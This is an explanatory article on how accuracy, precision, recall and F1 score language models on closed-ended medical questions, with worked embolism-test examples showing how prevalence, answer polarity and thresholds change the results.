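# Choosing between accuracy, precision, recall and F1 when AI models answer closed-ended medical questions

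## Closed-ended medical questions and the four counts behind every score

Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are four ways to turn a set of marked answers into a single score. Accuracy counts every right answer equally. Precision is the share of a system's flags that are correct, recall is the share of the cases it should have flagged that it did flag, and F1 combines the two. All four are older than large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but researchers now often use them to test these models in medicine. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025.

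Most tests of AI models' medical ability have used multiple-choice questions (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026, *Medmarks*). These are one kind of closed-ended question, which has a fixed list of possible answers, so a program with the answer key can mark the replies. Choosing which metric to compute from the marks is harder than the marking, because the same answers can score well on one metric and poorly on another.

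### Question formats

Five formats are common.

- Yes or no: "Is amoxicillin a penicillin?" The key holds "yes".
- Yes, no or maybe: the model reads the summary of a study and answers a question such as "Does daily walking lower blood pressure in people over 70?" "Maybe" is the right answer when the study's results are mixed.
- One best option: "A man with bleeding gums has eaten no fruit or vegetables for months. Which vitamin does he most likely lack?" Five lettered options follow, and option C, vitamin C, is the right one.
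- Several correct options: "Which of these drugs slow blood clotting: warfarin, heparin, apixaban, paracetamol, amoxicillin?" The model has to pick the first three and leave the other two.
- A closed question about an image: the model receives a chest X-ray and the question "Is there fluid around the left lung?"

The medical AI researcher Qiao Jin gives three benchmarks (standard test sets shared by many groups) as typical examples. MedQA takes its questions from medical licensing exams, and MedMCQA takes them from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. Each question in these two sets has one correct option. PubMedQA uses yes/no/maybe questions based on research abstracts.

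Closed-ended questions are popular largely because they are cheap to use. Nobody needs to pay a clinician to read the answers, and the computing costs little. Warner and colleagues spent between about $2 and $937 per model on rented chips to run open models on the automatically marked part of their benchmark suite. Closed-ended questions also appeal because a definite answer leaves less room for a marker's judgement, as Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating large language models and agents in healthcare*. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) add in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* that benchmarks allow repeatable comparisons between models and over time, and that doctors already know what it means to pass a licensing exam.

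Multiple-choice questions are an incomplete test of medical ability. Patients do not come with five answer options, as Jin observes, and a model can choose the right letter through faulty reasoning. Jin would still use such tests as an inexpensive screen, so that a model that cannot score above 60% on MedQA does not proceed to clinical evaluation. Gong and colleagues reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and found that leading models scored 84–90% on tests of exam knowledge and 45–69% on tests that imitate clinical work. Those ranges come from different tests with different scoring rules, so the gap does not cleanly measure what multiple-choice tests miss. The review's finding about uncertain answers matters more for the choice of metric. Only 3 of 18 knowledge benchmarks included questions to which "insufficient information" was a valid answer. On the others, the model has to choose an answer,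 and a lucky guess scores the same as a correct answer based on knowledge.

Gu (2025) found that models could often answer questions about images correctly with the image removed. A correct answer about an X-ray is therefore weak evidence that the model used the X-ray.

### From a written reply to a marked answer

A language model replies in text, so a marking program must extract its answer before comparing it with the key, which holds a letter or a word. Suppose the reply to the vitamin question is "Bleeding gums and no fresh food suggest scurvy, so the answer is (C) Vitamin C." The program first removes any separate reasoning that the model wrote before its reply. It then standardizes capitals, punctuation and spaces, looks for a phrase such as "the answer is", and extracts the letter, the option text, or both that follow. Here it extracts C, which matches the key, and marks the answer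 correct.

Warner and colleagues wrote a program of this kind after noticing in early runs that models were losing marks for correct choices in the wrong format. Small models and models with extra medical training broke the format most often, but even OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for something concise. The program also tries to detect negation, so that a reply ruling out option B is not counted as choosing B. No such program can interpret every reply. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) reports that a model can score poorly simply because it declines to answer or ignores the format.

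### The four counts

A hypothetical test has 1,000 vignettes (short descriptions of a patient), each followed by the question "Does this patient have a pulmonary embolism?" A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lungs. Missing one can be fatal, while a false alarm may send a healthy person for a scan or put them on a drug that makes bleeding more likely. According to the answer key, 100 of the patients have an embolism and 900 do not.

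Every case is positive or negative in the key, and every answer is a yes or a no. That gives four possible outcomes:

| | Embolism in the key | No embolism in the key |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP): a false alarm |
| Model answers no | False negative (FN): a missed diagnosis | True negative (TN) |

Researchers call this table a confusion matrix. *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes*, a 2026 scoping review, lists recall, precision, F1 and several other common metrics as derived from it.

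The positive class is the answer whose detection the evaluator wants to measure, even if that answer is bad news. It is usually "the disease is present" or "the note contains an error", but it need not be a medical finding. In *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, a 2026 study, language models chose which papers belonged in a medical review, and the positive class was "include this paper". A paper that both the published review and the model included was a true positive, and one that the review included but the model rejected was a false negative. The published review served as the answer key. The counts always measure agreement with the key, including any mistakes in it.

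The evaluator could also make "no embolism" the positive class in the embolism test. Every true positive would then become a true negative, and every missed diagnosis would become a false positive. Accuracy would stay the same, but precision, recall and F1 would generally change, so a published F1 means little unless the reader knows which answer counted as positive.

Now let three models, also invented, take the test:

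| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Number of yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 20 | 880 | 80 |
| Model B | 90 | 10 | 110 | 790 | 200 |
| Model C | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

Model B finds 30 embolisms that Model A misses, and it raises 90 more false alarms. Model C answers no to every question.

Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, or (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN). Model A answers 940 of 1,000 questions correctly, so its accuracy is 94%.

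Prevalence is the share of test cases that are positive in the answer key, here 10%. It depends on how people build the test set, not on the model, and they may set it deliberately or by accident. One team might collect equal numbers of patients with and without a clot, while another might include everyone who came to an emergency department with chest pain. Prevalence in the test set may therefore differ from prevalence in the clinic where someone later uses the model.

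Prevalence also determines the majority baseline, the accuracy of a system that always gives the most common answer. Model C does this and gets 900 of the 1,000 answers right, an accuracy of 90%. It would score the same without the vignettes. If 500 of the 1,000 cases were embolisms, it would score 50%.

Model C is also an extreme case of response bias, a tendency to favour one answer whatever the question. Chen, Xiang and colleagues mention a version found in multiple-choice tests, a tendency to favour the first option. The number of yes answers can hint at response bias. Model B leans towards yes, giving that answer 200 times although the key has only 100 embolisms. But its answers still depend heavily on the patient. It answers yes for 90 of the 100 patients with a clot (90%) and 110 of the 900 without (about 12%), whereas a model with nothing but bias would answer yes at the same rate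 in both groups. A lopsided total is therefore a reason to look at the four counts, but it doesn't show how much the answers depend on the patient.

### What medical evaluations report

Published evaluations use accuracy far more often than any other parameter. *A systematic review of large language model (LLM) evaluations in clinical medicine* (2025) covers 761 studies and 2,239 uses of evaluation parameters. Accuracy accounts for 419 of those uses, followed by readability with 95. Sensitivity (the usual medical name for recall) has 31, and specificity, the matching figure for negative cases, has 30. Precision and F1 are not among the 16 most common parameters. The reviewers copied each parameter's name verbatim, so "correctness" has its own entry with 34 uses, and a study that wrote "recall" would not have added to the count for "sensitivity". These naming differences are unlikely to explain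 the gap between 419 uses of accuracy and 31 of sensitivity.

Some of the higher published figures need careful reading. Bedi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, reviewed 519 studies and found that 95.4% assessed accuracy, while 1.2% assessed calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Accuracy in that review is a broad dimension of quality, so the 95.4% is not the share of studies that divided right answers by all answers. Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, found accuracy in 143 of 247 studies, or 57.9%, but they also used the word broadly, treating accuracy, F1 and the area under the curve (a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones) as equivalent indicators of correctness.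 This is convenient for a survey but would be a mistake on the embolism test, because accuracy counts Model A's 880 true negatives and F1 leaves them out. Their 247 studies also appear to come from the same pool of 761, so the two reviews are hardly independent.

Three scoping reviews from 2026, each covering a narrower area, report the metrics separately. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* covers 40 studies of models that work on children's medical records. *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI* covers 81 studies on diagnosing rare childhood diseases, though not all the studies use language models. *Tuning and clinical application of large language models in Traditional Chinese Medicine* covers 27 studies. A study can report several metrics, so the rows do not add up to 100%.

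| Review | Accuracy | Recall (sensitivity) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* | 50% | 22.5% | 30% |
| *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI* | 42% | 32.1% (sensitivity or specificity) | 17.3% |
| *Tuning and clinical application of large language models in Traditional Chinese Medicine* | 63% | 37% (precision and recall) | 33.3% |

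Accuracy still leads in all three, but by much less. The likely reason is the kind of task. An exam question with five options has no natural positive class, because option C stands for something different each time, so accuracy is the obvious metric. The Chinese medicine studies used accuracy for licensing exams and similar classification tasks, and precision and recall mostly for extracting named items from text and checking which ingredients go together in a formula. The rare-disease studies on screening commonly emphasised sensitivity. In a neighbouring field, *Challenges in the Classification of Cardiac Arrhythmias and Ischemia*, a 2026 review of deep learning on heart tracings, found that recall, accuracy and F1 were the three most common metrics. So a good part of accuracy's lead probably reflects how many evaluations use exam questions. But accuracy is used for detection tasks too.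 Stanford HAI gives classification accuracy as an example of the metric for yes/no questions in MedHELM, its suite of medical benchmarks.

Studies do not all calculate accuracy the same way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions*, compared models across 168 studies on accuracy alone. For the 33,838 multiple-choice questions, which came from 105 studies, they divided the number of correct answers by the number of questions. For open-ended questions, they used the share of answers that raters had judged "good" or "accurate". *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models*, a July 2026 evaluation with both single-answer and multiple-answer questions, uses a more demanding procedure. The evaluators presented each multiple-choice question five times, moved the correct answer through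 positions A to E, and counted the share of versions that the model got right. A model that always picked A would therefore score 20% on a single-answer question, wherever the original exam had put the correct answer.

None of these versions of accuracy shows whether the errors are missed diagnoses or false alarms. Model A scored 94% on the embolism test because it gave 60 wrong answers, of which 40 were missed diagnoses and 20 were false alarms. A model would also score 94% if it missed 60 embolisms and raised no false alarms, or if it found every embolism and raised 60 false alarms.

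## Precision and recall: false alarms and missed diagnoses

Recall is TP / (TP + FN), so every missed diagnosis lowers it, while false alarms don't affect it. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), so every false alarm lowers it. Doctors call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value." A third measure, specificity, is the share of negative cases that the model correctly labels negative, TN / (TN + FP).

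On the embolism test the three models score as follows:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | 60/100 = 60% | 90/100 = 90% | 0/100 = 0% |
| Specificity | 880/900 = 97.8% | 790/900 = 87.8% | 900/900 = 100% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | 60/80 = 75% | 90/200 = 45% | 0/0, undefined |

Model C never answers yes, so its precision is undefined and its perfect specificity is not evidence that it can identify negative cases. A model that always answered yes would likewise have perfect recall, so recall needs to be reported with specificity or precision.

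### Ruling out, screening and confirming

Recall and specificity describe how the model performs on patients whose condition is already known from the answer key. A doctor using the model has its answer but doesn't know the patient's condition. If the answer is yes, the doctor needs precision, which the review *Medical Diagnostic Tests* describes as the chance that a person with a positive test has the disease. If the answer is no, the doctor needs the negative predictive value, TN / (TN + FN). One in 23 patients cleared by Model A has a clot, compared with one in 80 for Model B.

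Model B is therefore the better tool for ruling a clot out. A model with high recall misses few sick patients, so a negative answer is useful evidence that the patient doesn't have the disease. High specificity makes a positive answer useful evidence of disease, because few healthy patients get one. *Beyond accuracy*, a paper on how diagnostic tests err, matches high sensitivity (recall) to ruling a disease out and high specificity to ruling it in.

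Screening usually calls for high recall too. In *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) give mammography for breast cancer as an example. They note that the decision to start a blood thinner for pulmonary embolism may instead call for higher specificity, given the risk of bleeding. Model A suits that decision better than Model B, though a quarter of its yes answers are still wrong. Precision also matters in screening because false alarms add to the workload. Model B would send 200 people for scans to find 90 clots.

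### Why precision changes with prevalence

Recall depends only on patients with the disease, and specificity only on patients without it. Changing the proportion of patients who have the disease therefore affects neither figure, as long as the patients within each group stay similar. Precision depends on both groups, so it changes with that proportion.

Take N patients, of whom a share p have the disease. The model finds recall × p × N of them, which is TP. It wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) × N of the others, which is FP. Putting both into TP / (TP + FP) cancels N:

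precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

For 1,000 patients, with each model's recall and specificity held fixed, this gives:

| Prevalence | Model B: correct yes answers | Model B: false alarms | Model B: precision | Model A: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 61 | 88% | 96% |
| 10% | 90 | 110 | 45% | 75% |
| 1% | 9 | 121 | 7% | 21% |

Model B is the same in every row, and it wrongly flags about 12% of healthy patients. When clots are rare, even this modest rate produces far more false alarms than there are clots.

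The positive likelihood ratio, recall / (1 − specificity), is the factor by which a yes multiplies the odds of disease. It is about 7.4 for Model B and 27 for Model A. *Medical Diagnostic Tests* counts anything above 10 as convincing evidence. But at 1% prevalence, nearly four in five of Model A's yes answers would still be wrong, because the odds start at 1 to 99 and multiplying them by 27 gives only 27 to 99.

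Prevalence can change which error is more common. At 10% prevalence, Model A misses 40 clots and raises 20 false alarms, while at 1% it would miss 4 and raise 22. Whether a model seems prone to missing diagnoses therefore depends partly on the test set.

A benchmark with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients is convenient for comparing models, but precision on it poorly predicts precision in clinical use. Model B has 88% precision on such a benchmark, but where 1% of patients have a clot, only about one in 14 of its yes answers would be correct. The same problem arises with any test set whose share of positive patients differs from that in clinical use. *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence* (2025) tested an image model on 1,109 patients, 89.4% of them positive, and reported a precision of 96.8%. With the same sensitivity (91.5%)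 and specificity (74.4%), the calculated precision is 78.1% at 50% prevalence and 28.4% at 10%.

A better forecast uses the formula with recall and specificity from the benchmark and prevalence from the clinic. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024), a review of AI for brain scans, gives the same formula and calls for adjusting for prevalence before comparing the precision of models that detect the same condition.

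The forecast assumes that recall and specificity are the same in the clinic as on the test set. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes but notes that study design and population can shift them. Textbook cases are easier to recognise than early or mild disease, so a test set full of them can overstate a model's recall. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed an association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point of added prevalence. If that trend held from 10% to 50% prevalence, specificity would fall by about 4 to 20 points, so the formula gives a first estimate and does not replace testing in the clinic.

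### A benchmark with 2% errors

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, report how class imbalance affected a real evaluation. Their main dataset, MedExpert, contains long answers to questions about mental health and prenatal care, and the task is to check those answers for factual errors. The positive class is a sentence that contains an error, so a missed case is an overlooked error. The checking system splits each sentence into separate claims, retrieves ten medical passages for each claim, and asks a language model whether the passages refute it.

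The full set has 224 sentences with errors and 9,950 without, a prevalence of about 2%. With GPT-5.4 as the checker, recall was 17.0% and F1 was 8.4%, which imply a precision of about 5.6%. A smaller set, MedExpert-gold, has 86 sentences with errors and 139 without, a prevalence of 38%. On this set, the same system had a precision of 56.4% and a recall of 25.6%. Huang and colleagues conclude that imbalance strongly affects precision while recall remains stable.

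Recall rose by almost nine points, but probably not because of prevalence. To make the gold set, five clinicians re-examined the sentences that earlier annotators had marked as wrong, upholding 86 and reclassifying 139 as correct. The published percentages imply that the checker flagged about 38 of the originally marked sentences in the test with the original labels and about 39 in the test with the gold labels, so its behaviour on them hardly changed. Under the original labels, all of those flags were hits, out of 224 errors, whereas under the gold labels 22 were hits, out of 86 errors, and the rest were false alarms.

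The precision comparison is also slightly flawed, because the gold set's "correct" sentences are ones someone once thought were wrong. But most of the tenfold gap comes from roughly 640 flags on correct sentences in the full set, nearly all of which the gold set leaves out.

### When "yes" means healthy

In the embolism test, yes always means disease, but in many benchmarks it can also mean healthy. *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) introduced VQA-RAD, a set of 3,515 questions that clinical trainees wrote about 315 images. One of its examples pairs "Are there abnormal findings in the lower lung fields?" with "Are the lower lung fields normal?" For the same lungs, one answer has to be yes and the other no. Current work still uses questions of the second kind. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate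 and Prospective Credit Assignment* (2026) shows a model answering "Is the lung healthy?" about a hazy chest X-ray from SLAKE, another image benchmark. The correct answer is no, meaning that the lung is not healthy.

If a scoring program always treats "yes" as the positive class, questions such as "Is the lung healthy?" reverse how false alarms and missed diagnoses are counted. Answering "yes" for a lung with pneumonia is a missed diagnosis, but the program counts it as a false positive. If the test also includes questions that ask whether disease is present, precision on "yes" combines the two errors and doesn't measure either one separately.

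This limits what readers can conclude from some published tables. *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 83.0% and a recall of 82.3% for its model on the closed-ended VQA-RAD questions. Neither figure is a rate of false alarms or missed diagnoses, regardless of whether yes or no counts as positive. The nearly even split of answers among VQA-RAD's freely worded questions (405 yes and 406 no) also does not mean that half the images show disease.

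Results for a single question can mislead in the same way. Wienholt and colleagues asked MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, about "No Finding", a label for normal chest X-rays. Its sensitivity was 0% and its specificity 100%. The positive class was "normal", so these figures mean that the model called every image abnormal. It missed no disease but raised a false alarm on every healthy patient. A reader who assumed that the positive class was disease would wrongly conclude that the model missed every case.

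The fix is simple but somewhat laborious. Before counting any answers, the evaluator marks which answer to each question means disease and sets aside questions such as "Is the heart seen in the image?", where neither answer is necessarily a diagnosis.

### Twenty-nine diagnoses in 380 notes

In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) avoided the polarity problem by always asking whether the patient had a given condition, according to the note. They gave 46 language models 380 notes from two US institutions and asked about 29 conditions, from hypertension to HIV, with a separate prompt for each note and condition, for a total of 11,020 yes/no questions per model. A medical student and a first-year radiology resident wrote the answer key under a senior radiologist's supervision. Its entries add up to 1,666 positives, a prevalence of 15%.

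Twelve models had an F1 above 70%. The table shows four of them, with approximate error counts calculated from the published percentages and the 1,666 positives.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Missed diagnoses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 83.1% | 650 | 210 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 66.7% | 78.8% | 550 | 300 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 68.5% | 76.7% | 520 | 350 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6% | 69.7% | 410 | 550 |

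Missed diagnoses were more common than false alarms in nine of the twelve models. The exceptions were Llama 3.3 70B and the two larger Llama 3.1 models. Recall and precision have the same numerator, TP, so recall is lower than precision exactly when misses outnumber false alarms. The raw counts understate the tendency to miss diagnoses, because the notes had more than five times as many absent conditions as present ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed a third of the conditions present and wrongly flagged about 3% of those absent.

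Two small models show the extremes of the trade-off between precision and recall. Qwen 1.5 0.5B answered yes to almost every question, so its recall was 100% and its precision was 15.1%, the same as the prevalence of the conditions. Qwen 2 VL 2B rarely answered yes, so its precision was 90.6%, but it found only 7.5% of the conditions.

Models did not always perform poorly on rare conditions. Only 12 of the 380 patients had HIV or AIDS, yet the Claude and GPT models matched the key on all 12 and raised no false alarms. Low prevalence reduces precision by making false alarms a larger share of a model's positive answers, so it did not reduce precision here.

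Newer open models (those whose weights anyone can download) tended to have higher precision and lower recall than older ones. Between Qwen 2 72B and Qwen 2.5 72B, precision rose from 76.7% to 80.9% and recall fell from 68.5% to 58.4%. The newer model would have been the worse choice for a hospital that wanted to find every patient with a given condition.

All 46 models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. No second reader labelled the notes for the answer key, so the rate of agreement between readers is unknown. Mukherjee and colleagues used one fixed prompt, which did not tell the models to separate current conditions from past ones, and a different prompt can change the balance between false alarms and missed diagnoses. They also excluded answers they could not read as yes or no, which had little effect except on four models that often failed to give a clear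 answer.

### Moving the balance without a visible threshold

Many older diagnostic programs output a number, say a 30% chance of disease, and their users choose the threshold above which the result counts as a yes. Lowering the threshold finds more disease but causes more false alarms. A chat model that replies only "yes" or "no" also has a threshold, but nobody chose it or can see it.

Wienholt and colleagues made the balance between false alarms and missed diagnoses adjustable. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). They computed a score by dividing the probability of "yes" at the start of the reply by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Ordinarily, the model in effect answers "yes" when this score is above 0.5. They used one set of images to choose the threshold for each finding that maximised sensitivity plus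 specificity, and tested these thresholds on another set.

For fluid around the lungs, a threshold of 0.072 raised MedGemma-27B's sensitivity from 70.0% to 85.0% and lowered its specificity from 90.0% to 79.2%. If one image in ten showed fluid, precision would drop from about 44% to 31%. For "No Finding", where the model had labelled every image abnormal, a threshold of 0.005 let it correctly identify 94.5% of the normal images and 69.6% of the abnormal ones. The best threshold was below 0.5 for 11 of 13 findings, so the model's answers were usually biased towards "no". The method requires token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

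Evaluators can also shift the balance between precision and recall by choosing which replies count as a yes. The MedExpert checker could answer "supported", "refuted", "no evidence" or "ambiguous". When only "refuted" counted as an error, precision on the gold set was 56.4% and recall was 25.6%. Counting "no evidence" and "ambiguous" as errors too, with the same replies from the model, raised recall to 55.8% and lowered precision to 47.1%.

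The easiest way to adjust a chat model's balance between false alarms and missed diagnoses is to change the prompt. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) studied whether models would send patients in written vignettes to the emergency department. In an earlier test on those vignettes, the consumer service ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of emergencies, with false alarms on about 10% of the other cases. Other models caught 94–100%, with false alarms on 12–28%. All the models that Yamin and colleagues evaluated were good at ranking cases by urgency, so the researchers attribute most of the difference to each model's threshold for sending a patient to the emergency department.

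The researchers then told the models how much worse a missed emergency was than a needless referral. In theory, this ratio determines the threshold for referral. If a miss is ten times as bad, the model should refer anyone whose chance of an emergency is above 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. With a ratio of five or ten, GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50% more of the emergencies without making more needless referrals. More capable models generally shifted in the intended direction, though Claude models shifted less than instructed. Small models with reasoning switched off barely changed.

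Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, got much worse results from a similar instruction. They asked four older open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to classify 768 patients as having a high or low risk of diabetes, and varied both the stated cost of each error and the wording. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording responded in the right direction and in the right order as the costs changed. The choice of models may explain much of the disagreement with Yamin and colleagues, whose weakest configurations also failed to respond. Either way, someone who adds "missing a clot is ten times worse than a false alarm" to a prompt has to measure recall and precision again to learn its effect.

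## How F1 weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm

On the embolism test, Model A has better precision (75% against 45%) and Model B has better recall (90% against 60%). F1 combines precision and recall into one number, so it ranks the two models even though each is ahead on one measure. The ranking implicitly treats a missed diagnosis as equal to a certain number of false alarms. That number depends on the model's score and has no connection with what happens to patients.

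F1 comes from document search. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces it to a 1979 textbook by Van Rijsbergen. A search engine should return the relevant documents and few others, and the irrelevant documents it correctly leaves out aren't counted. Researchers who extract information from text adopted the measure in 1992 and reportedly named it by accident after a different function in the same book. Health researchers, who traditionally used sensitivity and specificity, adopted it much later.

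### From precision and recall to F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals:

F1 = 2 / (1/P + 1/R)

Precision is TP / (TP + FP), so 1/P is (TP + FP) / TP. In the same way, 1/R is (TP + FN) / TP. The two add up to (2TP + FP + FN) / TP, which gives

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the three models on the embolism test:

- Model A: 120 / (120 + 20 + 40) = 0.667
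- Model B: 180 / (180 + 110 + 10) = 0.60
- Model C: 0 / (0 + 0 + 100) = 0

Model C's precision is undefined, but the formula with counts still gives it a score.

A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of its two inputs, and F1 is always less than twice the smaller one. Suppose a model flags only ten patients, all of whom have a clot. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%. The plain average of the two is 55%, which looks respectable for a model that misses 90 of 100 clots, while F1 is 18%. (A model that always answers yes has the same two figures the other way round, and the same F1.)

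Models A and B have the same plain average of precision and recall, 67.5%. Model A has the higher F1 only because F1 is the harmonic mean, which for a given plain average is higher when precision and recall are closer together.

Van Rijsbergen justified this kind of average by assuming that someone searching for documents who gives up a unit of precision for a unit of recall will be less willing to make the same trade again. Christen and colleagues point out that other averages, such as the geometric mean, fit this assumption equally well, so the choice of the harmonic mean looks arbitrary. The geometric mean would also put Model A ahead, by 67.1% to 63.6%. But an assumption about how people search for documents is a weak reason to prefer one embolism detector to another.

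The F1 formula does not include true negatives. Suppose we add 9,000 more healthy patients to the test, and both models correctly clear them all. Accuracy rises from 94% to 99.4% for Model A and from 88% to 98.8% for Model B, while both F1 scores stay the same. Leaving out true negatives keeps easy ones from inflating the score, but it also means that F1 does not show what share of healthy patients a model clears.

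### The exchange rate

The answer key fixes the number of true cases, TP + FN. Call it D, which is 100 on the embolism test. Replacing FN with D − TP in the formula gives F1 = 2TP / (TP + FP + D), and solving for FP gives

FP = (2/F1 − 1) × TP − D

At a given F1 score, one missed diagnosis counts as much as 2/F1 − 1 false alarms. If a model finds one more case but also raises that many more false alarms, its F1 stays the same. F1 rises if there are fewer extra false alarms than that and falls if there are more.

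At Model A's F1 of 0.667, the rate is two extra false alarms for each extra clot found. If Model A found 61 clots instead of 60 and raised 22 false alarms instead of 20, its F1 would be 122/183, which is still 0.667. The rate is 3 at an F1 of 0.5 and about 1.2 at 0.9.

Christen and colleagues give an example of three classifiers with the same F1, 0.769, on 1,000 cases of which 300 are positive. The exchange rate at that score is 1.6, and it links all three:

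| | Missed cases | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious classifier | 105 | 12 | 94.2% | 65.0% |
| Middle classifier | 50 | 100 | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Liberal classifier | 20 | 148 | 65.4% | 93.3% |

The liberal classifier finds 30 more cases than the middle one and raises 48 more false alarms, or 1.6 for each extra case. F1 is the same for the classifier that misses 105 cases and the one that misses 20, but if the cases were cancer, few doctors would consider those results equally good.

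The higher a model's F1, the fewer false alarms it takes to cancel the gain in F1 from finding one more case. It takes nine for a model with an F1 of 0.2 but just over one for a model with an F1 of 0.9, even though missing a clot is equally harmful with either model.

The exchange rate depends on F1, so it also changes with the test set. The MedExpert error checker described in the previous section had an F1 of 8.4% on the full set, where the exchange rate is about 23 false flags for each extra error found. On the smaller set with corrected labels, the same system was looking for the same kind of error, but its precision and recall give an F1 of about 35% and a rate below 5. If prevalence in the embolism test fell from 50% to 1% while recall and specificity stayed fixed, Model A's F1 would fall from 0.74 to 0.32 and its exchange rate would rise from 1.7 to 5.3.

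Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015) derived the same rate in a different way in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*. They proved that finding the classifier with the highest F1 is equivalent to minimising a weighted sum of errors, in which each miss has weight 2 − F and each false alarm has weight F, where F is the best F1 that any available classifier can reach. A miss therefore has 2/F − 1 times the weight of a false alarm. Nobody knows F before training, so their method trains classifiers at a range of weight ratios and keeps the one with the best F1. In a medical decision, people should instead decide first how bad each error is, and then look for the classifier that does the least harm.

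### Half the best F1

The exchange rate also determines which threshold gives the highest F1. Suppose a model gives each patient a probability p of embolism, and the probabilities are calibrated, so that 30% of the patients given a probability of 30% have an embolism. Changing one patient's answer from no to yes adds, on average, p true positives and 1 − p false alarms. The change raises F1 if (1 − p)/p is smaller than 2/F1 − 1, which simplifies to p > F1/2.

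Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved the general result in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a model with calibrated probabilities maximises F1 by answering yes whenever the probability of yes is at least half the best F1 it can achieve. The threshold is 33% if the best achievable F1 is 0.667, and 45% if it is 0.9. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold never exceeds 50%.

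By contrast, the harm-based threshold from the previous section is 1/(1 + c) when a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm. It depends only on c, so it doesn't change with the model or the other patients in the test.

The rule that maximises F1 can flag a patient in one test set but not in another, as an example adapted from Lipton and colleagues shows. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a clot. If everyone else in the test set has a lower chance, the rule flags this patient. If the test set is large and everyone else has a 50% chance, the best achievable F1 is about 0.67, the threshold is about 33%, and the rule does not flag the same patient. Whether a patient needs a scan should not depend on the other patients in the test set.

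This matters for chat models too, even when they reply only "yes" or "no". An evaluator who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the highest F1 is indirectly choosing a threshold, and that choice favours prompts whose balance of missed diagnoses and false alarms suits F1's weighting of the two.

### The price of a missed embolism

Model B finds 30 more embolisms than Model A but raises 90 more false alarms, or three for each extra embolism. At Model A's F1 score, two extra false alarms offset one extra embolism found, so switching to Model B lowers F1.

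Whether the move is a mistake depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose one missed embolism does as much harm as c false alarms. Model A's errors then do as much harm as 40c + 20 false alarms, and Model B's as much as 10c + 110. The totals are equal when c is 3. If a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, Model A does less harm (100 against 130). If it is ten times as bad, Model B does half as much harm as Model A (210 against 420).

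Liu and colleagues note that people usually see misses as worse than false alarms in clinical decisions. If a yes leads to a scan, a missed embolism is very likely worse than three unnecessary scans, so Model B is the better choice even though Model A has the higher F1. If a yes leads straight to a blood thinner, false alarms do more harm, so c is smaller and the case for Model B is weaker.

Accuracy would also have put Model A ahead. It counts every error equally, so its exchange rate is always one. F1's exchange rate is above one for any imperfect model, so F1 gives at least some extra weight to finding a case.

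To compare the two models, the evaluator only had to judge whether a missed clot is worse than three false alarms, not choose an exact value of c. The figure of three is the difference in false alarms between the models divided by the difference in misses. If one model makes fewer errors of both kinds, it is better at any value of c, and F1 also ranks it first.

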